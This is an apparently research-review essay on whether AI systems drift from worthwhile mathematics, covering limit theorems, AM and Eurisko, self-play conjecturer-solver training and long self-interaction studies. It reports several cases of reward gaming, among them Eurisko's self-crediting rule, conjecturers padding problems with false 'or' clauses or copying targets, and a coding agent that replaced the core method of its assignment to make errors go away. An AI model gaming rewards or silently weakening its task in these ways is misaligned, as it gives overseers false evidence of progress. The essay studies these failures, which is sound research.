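The first step in the proof shows that the adversary can limit the generator to at most about half of K. In nearly every round, the adversary reveals the first member of K that neither side has used, so it takes a new member for nearly every one the generator takes. The adversary must eventually list all of K, so it also has to reveal the members the generator took. It does this only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which are too rare to change the proportions.

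If only K is valuable, every statement in K′ but not in K is trivial, so a generator limited to finitely many trivialities can output only finitely many of these statements. If K′ is valuable instead, the generator receives the same literature and, being deterministic, produces the same output. It then misses almost all the unrecorded valuable statements, and its coverage is half of the share α.

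A generator with an unlimited allowance can use rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on to go through K′ in order, each time outputting the first unused member, whether or not it is in K. Each member of K′ has only finitely many before it, so the generator eventually reaches it. The generator still gets about half of K in the remaining rounds, which brings its coverage to α/2 + (1 − α), or 1 − α/2.

If α = 0.4, the literature will eventually contain 400 of the first 1,000 members of K′. The generator gets about 200 of these before the adversary does, so its coverage is 0.2 if it never sweeps. Sweeping adds the 600 members that never appear in the literature, which raises coverage to 0.8. The first million rounds include √1,000,000 = 1,000 sweep rounds, so at most 0.1% of the outputs in those rounds are trivial.

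The summary in the preprint, that covering unrecorded mathematics requires an infinite stream of trivia, could give the impression that both occur together. On the tight family they occur in different cases:

| | Only K is valuable | All of K′ is valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valuable statements in the literature | all | α |
| Coverage without sweeping | 1/2 | α/2 |
| Coverage with sweeping | 1/2 | 1 − α/2 |
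| Trivialities from sweeping | infinitely many, at a vanishing rate | none |

If K′ is valuable, the sweep produces new mathematics and no trivialities. If only K is valuable, it produces trivialities and gains nothing. The infinite stream of trivialities arises because the generator has no evidence about which case holds. A generator with some independent evidence would not have to produce it.

Other papers also distinguish between making a finite number of errors and making errors at a rate that falls to zero. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes a collection of languages on which a generator's error rate can fall to zero, though no generator is guaranteed to ever stop making errors. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) proves a similar separation between performing well on average and eventually making no more errors.

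### How much depends on the assumptions

The halves in these formulas come from the adversary. Cai and colleagues studied the original game, in which the adversary reveals the whole target, and let the generator make random choices. If the adversary fixes its order before seeing any outputs, the best guarantee rises from 1/2 to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Mathematicians don't order their publications to make a language model fail, so the 1/2 is probably too pessimistic.

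The gap between the two regimes would remain, however, even with a milder adversary. A generator that is allowed only finitely many trivialities must still omit almost all the unrecorded statements, whatever the order of the literature. With α = 0.4, its coverage could not exceed 0.4, while a sweep would still reach at least 0.6.

The assumption of unlimited time matters more. Coverage includes everything the generator outputs over an infinite run. With α = 0.4 and sweeps only in square-numbered rounds, the generator needs about 600², or 360,000, rounds to reach all 600 unrecorded statements among the first 1,000. In their own simulations with α = 1/3, Li and colleagues also needed a long run, 45 million rounds, to measure a coverage of 0.83 on the first 10,000 valuable statements.

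Sweeping in every second round would reach the same 600 statements by about round 1,200, but up to half the output would then be trivial if only K is valuable. So the claim that only the number of trivialities matters, not their rate, is true only in the limit. Anyone with a finite budget has to trade speed against waste. The proofs also allow generators to be arbitrary mathematical functions, with no limit on computation. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation*, study the computational barriers to generation, and Li and colleagues leave open whether their result still holds if the generator must be efficient.

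In the model, the set H never changes and every statement is either in it or not, but actual relevance is a matter of degree and changes as mathematics develops. The twentieth variation on a result is usually worth less than the first, while in the model a new power of 10 is always as valuable as the last. The order used to measure density can represent importance, and Cai and colleagues allow people to rank the same statements differently. They prove that a generator can achieve the best guarantee for any finite number of rankings at once, though everyone still has to agree on which statements are in the target.

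The sharp formula is also specific to the tight family, and the guarantee of 1 − α/2 does not extend to every countable list. For any countable list, a sweep covers at least 1 − α of H, which is the share that the literature leaves out. Li and colleagues conjecture that, for α up to 1/2, the best possible coverage is only 1 − α if the literature is a sparse set with no structure the generator could use.

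The generator sometimes needs no trivialities. In Theorem 4.1's example, a statement is valuable if it has a short enough description in a certain system of abbreviations. The candidate sets form a descending chain, and each has a single statement as its tell-tale, which rules out every smaller candidate once it appears in the literature. The generator can then output exactly the unseen valuable statements. The theorem assumes that the literature will eventually contain everything valuable, and Li and colleagues do not know what happens if it doesn't. Even so, the example suggests that the need for trivialities depends on how easily examples reveal the pattern of value. If real mathematical value has a lot of learnable structure, the tight family may be a poor guide to it.

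The central argument is short enough to check by hand, but the full proofs are in ordinary prose, and papers in this field sometimes contain mistakes. Li and Zhang (2026) translated results from 30 of the field's papers into Lean in *GenLimitLib*. (This Li is Shuangping Li of Yale, not the first author of *Flood and Harvest*.) Of 405 claims, they list 14 as inconsistent or contradicted in their present form and 5 as having incomplete proofs or unclear statements. They also found and repaired a gap in one published proof without changing the theorem.

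### Advice to people who build provers

An appendix to *Flood and Harvest* applies the theorems to practical questions, including one about a pipeline that certifies 100,000 mostly shallow statements a day. Li and colleagues answer that the shallowness is not a fault in itself, because a generator that aims to cover unrecorded mathematics must keep risking trivialities forever. They add that trivialities can be a vanishing share of the output, which seems the more useful point. On the square-number schedule, at most 316 of 100,000 outputs would be trivial, so the theorem does little to justify a pipeline whose output is nearly all trivial.

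They also consider filtering. If a system publishes only finitely many trivialities, its published list is subject to the lower limit of α/2. They therefore recommend keeping an archive of everything and a selected list for readers. This seems sensible, but someone or something has to make the selection, and by Theorem 3.1 the checker can't.

According to the appendix, a stronger checker or a larger formal library would not help either, because selectivity has to come from examples of valuable mathematics. The theorem is therefore consistent with Lehman's suggestion that a model can pick up taste from human writing, and rules out only the possibility of getting it from Lean. Human writing also gives a model more information than the bare list of theorems that the generator receives, because papers often explain why a result matters.

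### Whether the theorems imply drift

None of these theorems implies that the share of irrelevant output will grow. The sweeping generator receives no feedback on its outputs, yet the upper bound on its share of trivialities falls from 10% after 100 rounds to 0.1% after a million. However, it keeps receiving new literature, while a language model that works alone for a week with fixed parameters has only the examples it started with.

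Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second theorem is closer to that situation. If the list of candidates is finite, then after a fixed number of examples a generator can keep producing new members of the target forever, with no more examples or feedback. Some groups of candidates may have only finitely many strings in common, so the generator waits until it has seen more examples than any such group shares. The candidates that still fit must then have infinitely many strings in common, and all of those strings belong to the target.

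If the target is the set of valuable statements, this generator stays relevant indefinitely by itself, so drift is not logically necessary. But this result relies on the generous assumption that the true H is on a finite list, and the generator may stay in a very narrow part of H.

The theoretical result most favourable to the drift argument concerns generators that learn from their own output. In *Language Generation with Replay* (2026), Racca, Valko and Sanyal let the adversary mix a generator's earlier outputs into the examples the generator learns from. This is harmless if some fixed number of examples is enough for every candidate on the list. If the number depends on the target, or on both the target and the order of the examples, a generator can handle some lists with clean examples but not with mixed ones.

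They concern the decline of models trained on machine-written text, not mathematics, but the target could equally be H. A trivial machine-made theorem added to the examples would then look like part of the literature, and a proof checker would accept it. A training pipeline that adds its own theorems to its examples could have this problem, though labelling those theorems would let it ignore them.

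## Programs that invent their own mathematical problems

In theory, a system that learns from its own output can lose track of what is valuable. Programs that set their own mathematical problems give some evidence about whether this happens in practice. The earliest well-known one ran in the 1970s, and the newest are language models that write problems for other models to train on.

### AM and its interest scores

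Douglas Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford, finished in 1976, was AM, a program that looked for new concepts and conjectures in elementary mathematics. He started it with about a hundred concepts, mostly from set theory, such as sets, lists and equality, but did not include numbers. Each concept had a record with spaces for its definition, its examples and a numerical score for how interesting it was. Lenat also wrote about 250 rules of thumb, which he called heuristics. Some were for suggesting what to explore, and others were for scoring the results.

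AM kept an agenda of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalizing its definition. It calculated each task's priority from the reasons its heuristics attached to it, carried out the highest-priority task, and added any new tasks that came up. It did not try to prove its conjectures. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* that it judged them by a set of principles and by evidence it had gathered itself.

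In one of its most impressive steps, AM arrived at the idea of number by relaxing its definition of equality. It had tested random pairs of objects for equality and found that few were equal, so it tried to loosen the definition. In Lisp, the programming language Lenat used, two lists are equal if their first elements are equal and the rest of the lists are equal too. AM dropped the requirement about first elements, which left a definition that compared only the lengths of the lists. Lists of the same length can stand for a number. AM went on to find prime numbers and to conjecture that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way.

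AM's output got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute the program's limits to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. The heuristics Lenat had written with sets in mind were a poor guide to what mattered about numbers. The interest scores could not correct this, since they came from the same fixed heuristics.

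Lenat and Brown also thought that AM owed much of its early success to Lisp. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small change to a short definition, like the change to equality, often produces another meaningful concept. A small change to a long definition is less likely to, which may also help explain the decline.

This looks like drift, but the evidence is thin. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as an example of a wider problem in AI research, where people built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas behind them. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat agreed with their general point but wished they had examined somebody else's program. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody ran follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. In particular, nobody seems to have measured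 what share of its concepts were dull early and late in a run.

With his next program, Eurisko, Lenat tried to remove what *EURISKO* calls AM's "ultimate failure". Eurisko treated heuristics as concepts, so it could invent new ones and score them by how much they contributed. One of the first rules it invented quickly earned nearly the highest possible score but was useless. Its developers found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

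Neither program led to the rapid progress that people had expected. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

### Filters against dull conjectures

Later programs used stricter filters. Graffiti, which the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, proposed inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, which are networks of points and lines. It kept a new conjecture only if, for at least one graph in its collection, the conjecture gave a tighter bound than every conjecture it had already kept. For example, if the existing conjectures implied that a quantity was at most 10 for a particular graph, a new one that allowed 12 added nothing for that graph. This filter removes weaker versions of existing conjectures, but it still accepts a tighter bound on a quantity nobody cares about.

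HR, which Simon Colton and colleagues developed in the following decade, scored concepts on several measures, including their novelty and the simplicity of their definitions. Here too, people decided beforehand what would count as interesting. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) is part of newer work in which a program learns how to measure interestingness.

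### Self-play between a conjecturer and a solver

Most recent systems use self-play instead of scoring how interesting a problem is. Self-play became famous through programs that mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves. In the mathematical version, a conjecturer writes problems and a solver tries to prove them. The two can be separate models or one model in both roles.

Each round of the loop works as follows:

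1. The conjecturer writes a batch of formal statements.
2. The solver makes several attempts at each one.
3. A proof checker marks the attempts, and the solver trains on the accepted proofs.
4. The conjecturer trains on its own problems, with more weight on those that earned a high reward.

The conjecturer's reward for a problem usually depends on the solver's success rate, s. The reward is 1 − s if the solver succeeds at least once, and 0 if it never does. If two of eight attempts succeed, s is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75. If all eight succeed, the reward is 0. As the solver improves, the conjecturer has to write harder problems to earn the same reward, so in principle both can keep improving forever. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) analyses when a loop like this can enlarge the set of theorems the solver can prove.

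This reward removes the incentive to produce many easy problems, but the conjecturer can still make problems hard in contrived ways. For example, it can take a statement that the solver can prove and join it to several false ones with "or". The combined statement is true because one part is, but the solver has to work out which part to prove, so it will sometimes fail and the conjecturer will earn a good reward. The solver learns very little mathematics from this, and nobody would want the theorem.

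### Minimo: starting from the axioms

Poesia and colleagues built a system called Minimo, which is close to a pure test of mathematics without human examples. Its language model starts with random parameters, so it has not been trained on any papers or textbooks. It receives only the axioms of a subject and a formal language for stating propositions. The subjects were propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory (the study of operations that can be undone).

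A formal system leaves open which statement to work on, unlike chess, where the rules fix the starting position. Minimo aims to choose statements that are hard for its current solver but still provable.

A model with random parameters would write gibberish, so the software lets it choose only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. The model writes 200 conjectures per round, and a search procedure tries to prove each one. The system then measures the probability the model assigns to each proof found. It labels the least probable 10 per cent "hard" and the most probable half "trivial", and uses these labels to train the model to write harder conjectures on request.

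At first the search proves only 10 to 20 per cent of the conjectures, so the system also learns from its failures. It can do this because a failed search usually proves something else along the way. For example, an attempt to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may lead to a proof of 2 + 1 = 3, which the system adds to its examples of true statements. When Poesia and colleagues removed this feature, the provable conjectures became easy and remained so.

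With the feature in place, the conjectures did get harder over five rounds:

| | Average proof length, first and last round | Longest proof, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 and 5 steps | 4 and 9 steps |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 and 4.21 steps | 5 and 11 steps |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 and 3.35 steps | 4 and 7 steps |

As the solver practised on its own conjectures, it also got better at proving theorems that people care about. Poesia and colleagues tested it on 35 theorems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and on 10 levels of a game that teaches people to use Lean, none of which it had trained on. The test was small, and the theorems were elementary.

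The conjectures themselves are much less encouraging. Early ones in group theory included e = e, where e is the identity, the element that changes nothing. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was:

for every g, if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

Multiplying by e has no effect, so the left side is e and the right side is (g⁻¹)², which is also e by the condition. After five rounds, the system had gone from e = e to a nine-step restatement of it.

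Poesia and colleagues acknowledge that Minimo usually makes its conjectures harder by making them longer. They attribute this to its fixed library. Minimo starts every proof from the axioms and can't name a new concept or reuse a theorem it has already proved. Mathematicians, however, build up definitions that let them state deep results briefly. AM, by contrast with Minimo, could define new concepts but couldn't prove anything.

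Minimo is weak evidence for drift in the strict sense, because its conjectures were trivial from the beginning. It is better evidence that difficulty and relevance are separate, since its problems improved steadily by its own measure of difficulty, but hardly anyone would call the last ones more interesting than the first.

### STP: starting from a model that knows mathematics

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) starts with language models already trained on human mathematics. The conjecturer is given a theorem that the solver has proved, its proof, and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. The solver then makes 32 attempts to prove each conjecture and each LeanWorkbook theorem it has not yet proved. LeanWorkbook is a collection of about 89,000 formal statements based on problems from people.

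Dong and Ma expected that a reward for difficulty alone would cause trouble, so they trained the conjecturer only on conjectures that met several conditions:

- The solver succeeded in at least one attempt but no more than a quarter of them.
- The proof of the conjecture used the lemma that the conjecturer had received.
- The conjecture was not among the 20 per cent with the shortest proofs for their length.

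They call the last condition an elegancy filter. A long statement with a short proof often contains material irrelevant to the proof, so the filter discourages problems that are hard only because they are complicated.

Dong and Ma then gave more weight to conjectures that resembled the remaining unproved theorems. They feared that the conjecturer might otherwise end up producing one kind of problem, because a reward calculated separately for each conjecture does not require variety. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) nevertheless lists as a weakness of STP that its conjectures still tend to concentrate on particular topics, even when the starting theorems are diverse.

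The method worked well as training. Over 48 rounds, the system generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5 per cent of LeanWorkbook, compared with about 13 per cent for the previous best method, which had no conjecturer. Even a perfect system would not prove every statement. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand and judged 13 of them unprovable, often because the original problem had left out a condition.

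The second experiment, with a different proof checker, Isabelle, shows why the conjectures helped. At one stage, the solver generated 2.5 million attempted proofs of LeanWorkbook theorems it had not yet proved, and only 131 were correct. Training on so few successes has almost no effect. The solver proved at least 47 per cent of the conjectures, which gave it far more to learn from.

Dong and Ma print three hand-picked conjectures from the last round of the Lean experiment. One starts from the sum of the geometric series √5/4 + √5/16 + √5/64 + … and generalizes it by replacing √5/4 with a variable a. This is a real generalization, though it unnecessarily requires a to be between 0 and 1. Another states that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1. This is true but weaker than the known fact that the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma call it "somewhat unusual" and doubt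 that anyone would include it in a dataset, but they think it may help the solver connect algebra with number theory.

An exercise can therefore be useful to a solver without being worth publishing. Self-play researchers mostly measure how many target problems the solver can prove after practising. This is a reasonable test of whether the conjectures are useful for training, but not of whether mathematicians would want to know the results.

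### What happened without a judge of relevance

The idea of judging conjectures by their relevance to a target problem predates current models. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) considers a prover that practises on 100 known theorems and Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem about sums of primes. The prover would master the theorems and then stop improving, because the gap between them and Goldbach's conjecture is too large. The paper proposes generating conjectures in between and estimating the value of each for the target.

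Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tested a version of this idea over 200 rounds. Their targets were 3,323 formal problems, from school to undergraduate level, that remained after they removed many that were easy or appeared to be false. For each unsolved target, the conjecturer wrote a simpler problem meant to help with it. The solver made eight attempts at every target and every new problem.

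They added a third model, the Guide, which scores each new problem. All three models started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a fairly small model specialized for Lean. The Guide gives up to 5 points for relevance to the target, takes away points for a complicated conclusion, and takes away a point for unnecessary conditions. With r for relevance, c for complexity from 0 to 4, and u equal to 1 if there are unnecessary conditions and 0 otherwise, the score is

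r + (2 − c) + (1 − u),

except that it is 0 if c is 3 or 4. The training software multiplies this by the reward for difficulty. A relevant lemma with r = 4, a simple conclusion and no unnecessary conditions gets a score of 7. If the solver succeeds in two of its eight attempts, the reward is 7 × 0.75 = 5.25. A pile of unrelated clauses joined by "or" earns nothing, however hard it is.

Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. They report how many targets each version had solved at least once, and they fitted curves to estimate where this number would level off.

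| Version | Conjecturer sees a target | Guide scores problems | Conjecturer keeps learning | Targets solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | yes | yes | yes | levels off at 67.1% |
| Without the Guide | yes | no | yes | levels off at 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer | yes | no | no | fewer than without the Guide, more than with no conjecturer |
| Without targets or Guide | no | no | yes | no more than with no conjecturer |
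| No conjecturer | – | – | – | levels off 7% below the full method |

The version without the Guide was close to a controlled demonstration of drift. Fewer than 10 per cent of the target problems have conclusions that list alternatives joined by "or", but after about 4 million outputs, the share among the conjecturer's own problems rose to more than 80 per cent. Its conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. One target problem was about the sides of a triangle. By round 195, the conjecturer without the Guide was writing a convoluted string of alternatives for it, while the one with the Guide was writing a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is a sensible way to split the proof into cases.

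The collapsed conjecturer produced more solvable problems than the one with the Guide, so it scored well on its own reward. Lean had also verified every proof that the solver trained on. But the extra problems did not help the solver prove more targets.

However, the Guide's effect on the number of solved targets was modest, and much less clear than the collapse into long statements. The full method was ahead throughout the run, but the estimated final difference was only 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 of the 3,323 problems. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, because their estimates vary by about that much when they refit the curve to part of the data.

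Showing the conjecturer a target made a bigger difference. The versions without the Guide and without targets both rewarded only difficulty, with no check on relevance. The version that saw targets did far better than training with no conjecturer. The version without them did no better than that baseline, although it wrote many difficult problems. Its prompt asked for theorems that were "interesting and mathematically meaningful", but this evidently did not make up for the lack of a particular problem to work towards.

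Freezing the conjecturer also prevents it from learning to exploit the reward, but the solver soon mastered every problem the frozen conjecturer could write. A conjecturer has to keep changing to remain useful, and each change is another chance for it to learn to exploit the reward.

After 4 million outputs of ordinary training, with no conjecturer, the solver had failed on 1,346 targets. The full method solved almost a tenth of these, though it used 8 million outputs. It also overtook STP, which had led early on. After 6.3 million outputs, the small model had solved more targets than a model almost 100 times larger could solve with four attempts at each.

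### Copying the target

The conjecturer can also exploit a reward for relevance. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a reward based on how a problem would change the solver. Training a model on a proof involves computing a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. If the gradients for two problems point the same way, training on one should also help with the other. The conjecturer therefore gets a higher reward the more closely its problem's gradient matches the direction of a reference problem's gradient.

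The Lean experiments used the same 3,323 targets. The reference was a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the conjecturer could see its statement, so copying the theorem would give the closest match. By round 75, 96 per cent of the eligible conjectures were near copies of the theorem that the conjecturer had seen, and many differed only in variable names. With a reward for difficulty alone, the share of near copies had fallen below 1 per cent by round 40.

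The developers fixed this by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new statement differs from the old one. Copying fell below 0.5 per cent. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward, and it had reached 2,010 with 40 per cent less computation. A reward for difference alone did worse than the difficulty reward. Each of these results comes from a single run, and the gap of 21 targets could easily be due to chance.

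A companion experiment with programming tasks provides somewhat stronger evidence, because its main comparison used three runs per method. The model wrote and solved small programming problems. The reference was a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems, which the model could not copy because it never saw them when writing tasks. The average score on five mathematics tests was 50.4 per cent, against 47.7 per cent with the difficulty reward. A single run in which the model received no reward for the problems it wrote scored 48.0 per cent. Judging by that one run, rewarding difficulty did not help with mathematics, although it had helped with programming.

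*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, suggests that such failures are not specific to particular rewards. According to the survey, *Survive or Collapse* (2026) argues that self-play depends on controlling which problems enter the training set and on tying the reward to something real, and that it normally collapses if either fails. A proof checker ties the solver's reward to valid proofs, but it does not limit how much contrived material enters the training set.

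### What this means for models working alone

These experiments are fairly good evidence on one part of the drift argument, that a proof checker and a reward for difficulty do not keep a conjecturer on worthwhile problems. This fits the theorem that a checker cannot distinguish valuable statements from trivial ones. The experiments also show that training can make the choice of problems worse over time. The length of the experiment matters too. Minimo ran for five rounds, and Bailey and colleagues think they saw the collapse only because they trained for longer than earlier researchers had.

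The results are less clear about whether a model needs people to correct it. The Guide was a copy of the same small model, and nobody supervised it during the run. Its scores kept the conjecturer from collapsing for 200 rounds, which supports the view that a model can partly correct itself. But before this run, Bailey and colleagues had watched a long trial run, identified what was wrong with the problems, and changed the Guide's instructions to penalize those faults. People also supplied the targets, so the system never had to decide what was worth proving.

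The Guide stayed fixed while the conjecturer learned to produce problems that it rated highly. Given enough time, a conjecturer might produce useless problems that still get high ratings, much as Eurisko's rule gained undeserved credit. Bailey and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they expect the hardest targets to need more than a fixed Guide and suggest training it on which problems led to a solution.

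All of this concerns training. A frontier model that works on mathematics for a week usually has fixed parameters, so it is not under the same pressure to exploit a reward. It is also far more capable than the models in these loops. At the start of training, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B put new problems in the required format only about half the time. A larger model might write better problems, as Bailey and colleagues expect, or find subtler ways to exploit the reward. They kept the model's size constant, so they did not test which would happen.

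## Language models that run for long on their own text

Even without further training, a model could drift if small departures from relevant work add up in its context. The most direct test would be to let a frontier model work on mathematics for days, once with outside feedback and once without. Researchers have tried parts of this design separately, mostly in much shorter runs and on tasks other than research mathematics.

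### Self-critique without outside input

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested how outside input affects self-critique. Three small models worked on arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks and revised their answers, in 144 sequences of ten iterations each. In half of the sequences, the model received only its previous answer and an instruction to improve or correct it. In the other half, it also received one outside check at the third iteration, such as a calculation or a factual look-up, and then continued alone.

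The main measure was normalized edit distance, which is roughly the share of the text that has to change to turn one answer into the next. Without the check, it fell by more than half:

| Model | Change at iterations 1–2 | Change at iterations 6–7 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.172 | 0.071 | 59% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.143 | 0.023 | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.265 | 0.167 | 37% |
| All three | 0.193 | 0.087 | 55% |

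Accuracy on the arithmetic and coding tasks stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the models were mostly rewording their answers rather than correcting them. In the sequences with an outside check, the amount of change rose by 28 per cent, from 0.148 at the second iteration to 0.190 at the fourth, and the answers kept changing afterwards. The check could be a single calculation, so the study covers external feedback in general and does not isolate feedback from people.

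Change in a text is a poor measure of progress, especially in mathematics. A one-character change, such as replacing < with ≤, can make a false theorem true, and rewording a whole proof may not change its argument. Almost any new material, even an irrelevant fact, might have made the models rewrite more, but DeVilling did not test this. The paper also gives no accuracy figures for the sequences with a check, so we can't tell whether the check improved the answers.

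The prompt may explain part of the result, because it told the models not to add new information except when the outside check was in effect, which would encourage their answers to settle. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions an experiment by Tacheny in which the prompt's design strongly influenced whether such a loop settled or kept exploring. The unchecked answers also did not fully settle. By DeVilling's criterion, only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unchecked sequences levelled off, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was still changing its answers more in the late iterations than Claude 3 Haiku had in the early ones.

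DeVilling's LessWrong post about the study, *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*, is more cautious than its title. DeVilling accepts that models can correct themselves when they have outside checks, and notes that the study did not include the larger models of the time.

Even if this result holds, a model that keeps rewording one answer has stopped making progress but has not drifted from its question. The study is better evidence for the narrower claim that a model without outside input may fail to repair its mistakes. DeVilling also excludes theorem proving from mirror loops, so a model that uses Lean would not be in one even if no people were involved.

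### Conversations with no task

When two copies of a model talk without a task, their conversations give some idea of what the model writes about by default. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report from May 2025, Anthropic analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies of the model. In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They moved on to profuse gratitude and then to spiritual themes, and often ended with emojis or blank space. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the Anthropic researcher who set up the conversations recalled that basically all of them followed this path.

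Claude Opus 4 also sometimes entered the spiritual state when it had a task. In automated safety tests that gave it a specific job or role, about 13 per cent of interactions reached the state within 50 turns. This is closer to drift, since the model left its assigned work. If the chance of entering the state were constant, it would be about 0.28 per cent per turn, and about 75 per cent of interactions would enter it within 500 turns. But the rate may not be constant, and some of the tasks were deliberately harmful, so it would be rash to apply this figure to a model that is proving theorems.

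Ko and Geiping mention one explanation, that each copy returns slightly more enthusiasm than it receives, so a small bias grows with every exchange. They describe the phenomenon as poorly understood. If the explanation is right, the phenomenon is an example of the accumulation that the drift argument assumes.

The strangest material came from conversations that the software forced to continue. When the copies could end a conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after the philosophy and gratitude but before the spiritual phase. A research harness that keeps prompting a model after it has finished its useful work might have a similar effect. Abdelmoneum and colleagues saw something like this when their system kept editing papers that were already good enough.

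Later models end up elsewhere. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives approximate figures from 200 conversations per model:

| Model | Most common topic | Most common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | the conversation itself (50%) | exchanges of single emojis (65%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | performativity (46%) | exchanges of single emojis (57%) |
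| Claude Mythos Preview | uncertainty (50%) | circular discussion of being unable to stop (55%) |

The spiritual ending occurred in 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations but disappeared from version 4.5 onwards. Because the ending varies between models, it probably depends on how Anthropic trained each one. The tendency to end in some repetitive state has lasted longer.

Ko and Geiping had pairs of language models from several companies debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the numbers for its replies moved towards values typical of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend.

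In debates between two different models, Claude Haiku influenced its partners more than they influenced it, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This is a reason to be cautious about using a second model as a critic, because it may become less independent during a long exchange. But Ko and Geiping studied the models' style and stances, and did not test whether their criticism became less accurate.

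### Why there is so little mathematics

Mathematics is not among the leading topics in any of these conversations. Agentic Workflows Book's *The Anti-Perelman* (2026), a blog post written by Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the more than 9,000 exchanges between two copies of Claude in the Infinite Backrooms project contain no conjecture or proof sketch. According to the post, models with tools and explicit goals can nevertheless solve all 12 problems of the Putnam, a difficult university competition. It attributes the difference to training on human preferences, on the grounds that most raters find consciousness more interesting than the gaps between prime numbers.

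This is an opinion piece, and it doesn't explain how anyone searched the 9,000 exchanges. It also describes the models behind the conversations and the mathematics as essentially the same, though one of its mathematical examples is Google's AlphaEvolve. The contrast is still useful because competition results are evidence of what a model can do, and the free conversations add evidence of what it writes when nothing in the prompt calls for mathematics. An invitation to talk freely with another AI is more likely to prompt a discussion of AI minds than of number theory. A user can change the subject by naming a problem, so the lack of mathematics is the models' default behavior rather than an inability.

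Models left to themselves behave differently in other set-ups. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models as agents, three times each, for ten work cycles per run. Each agent kept a memory between cycles and was told in its prompt that it had no task and could do what it wanted. Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised about its own nature in all three of its runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 worked on projects in all six of theirs.

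One of the o3 agents began with the way ants find routes by following chemical trails. It proposed a search algorithm with a second, negative trail that steers the search away from bad routes. It wrote equations for a toy version with two routes and derived conditions for stable behaviour. It then wrote a test program, which it could not run, and found four bugs by working through the code in text.

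A model with no assigned task did some mathematics and kept to one project for ten cycles. It had little human contact, since the o3 agents sent their operator less than one message per run on average. The mathematics had a possible use, but nobody tested whether the algorithm worked.

In one of the Claude Opus 4.1 runs, the agent connected Gödel's incompleteness theorems with its ideas about emergence, and the human operator questioned the connection. The agent then wrote that it tended towards "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and turned to scientific theories. But it used them to discuss its own possible consciousness, so the correction affected its method more than its topic.

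### Research agents that simplify their task

Agents with an assigned task can abandon it even when they get feedback. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, tried to have language models produce papers on machine learning with as little human help as possible. They divided the work among six agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. The first generated an idea from two existing papers.
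2. The second turned the idea into testable hypotheses.
3. The third planned the experiments.
4. The fourth evaluated the results.
5. The fifth chose what to revise after a failure.
6. The sixth outlined the paper.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the paper. The agents shared a folder of files, so each worked largely from text the others had written.

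Trehan and Chopra took four of the generated ideas through this process, and three failed. The fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

One failed attempt was meant to train a model of an unpredictable environment together with a planner that searches a tree of possible actions. The program was so slow that it completed less than 1 per cent of the required training steps in an hour. Claude Code treated the delay as an error and replaced the tree search, which was central to the idea, with a simpler standard method. Trehan and Chopra call this "implementation drift" and list it as a main cause of all three failures.

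Running the code gave the agent plenty of external feedback through error messages and time limits. This feedback showed whether the code ran, but not whether it still tested the original idea. Simplifying the idea was an easy way to remove the errors, so the feedback helped cause the drift. Lean could have the same effect on a model that can edit its theorem, because weakening the statement may make a failing proof pass. Locking the formal statement prevents this, but it is hard to specify a research idea precisely enough to lock it.

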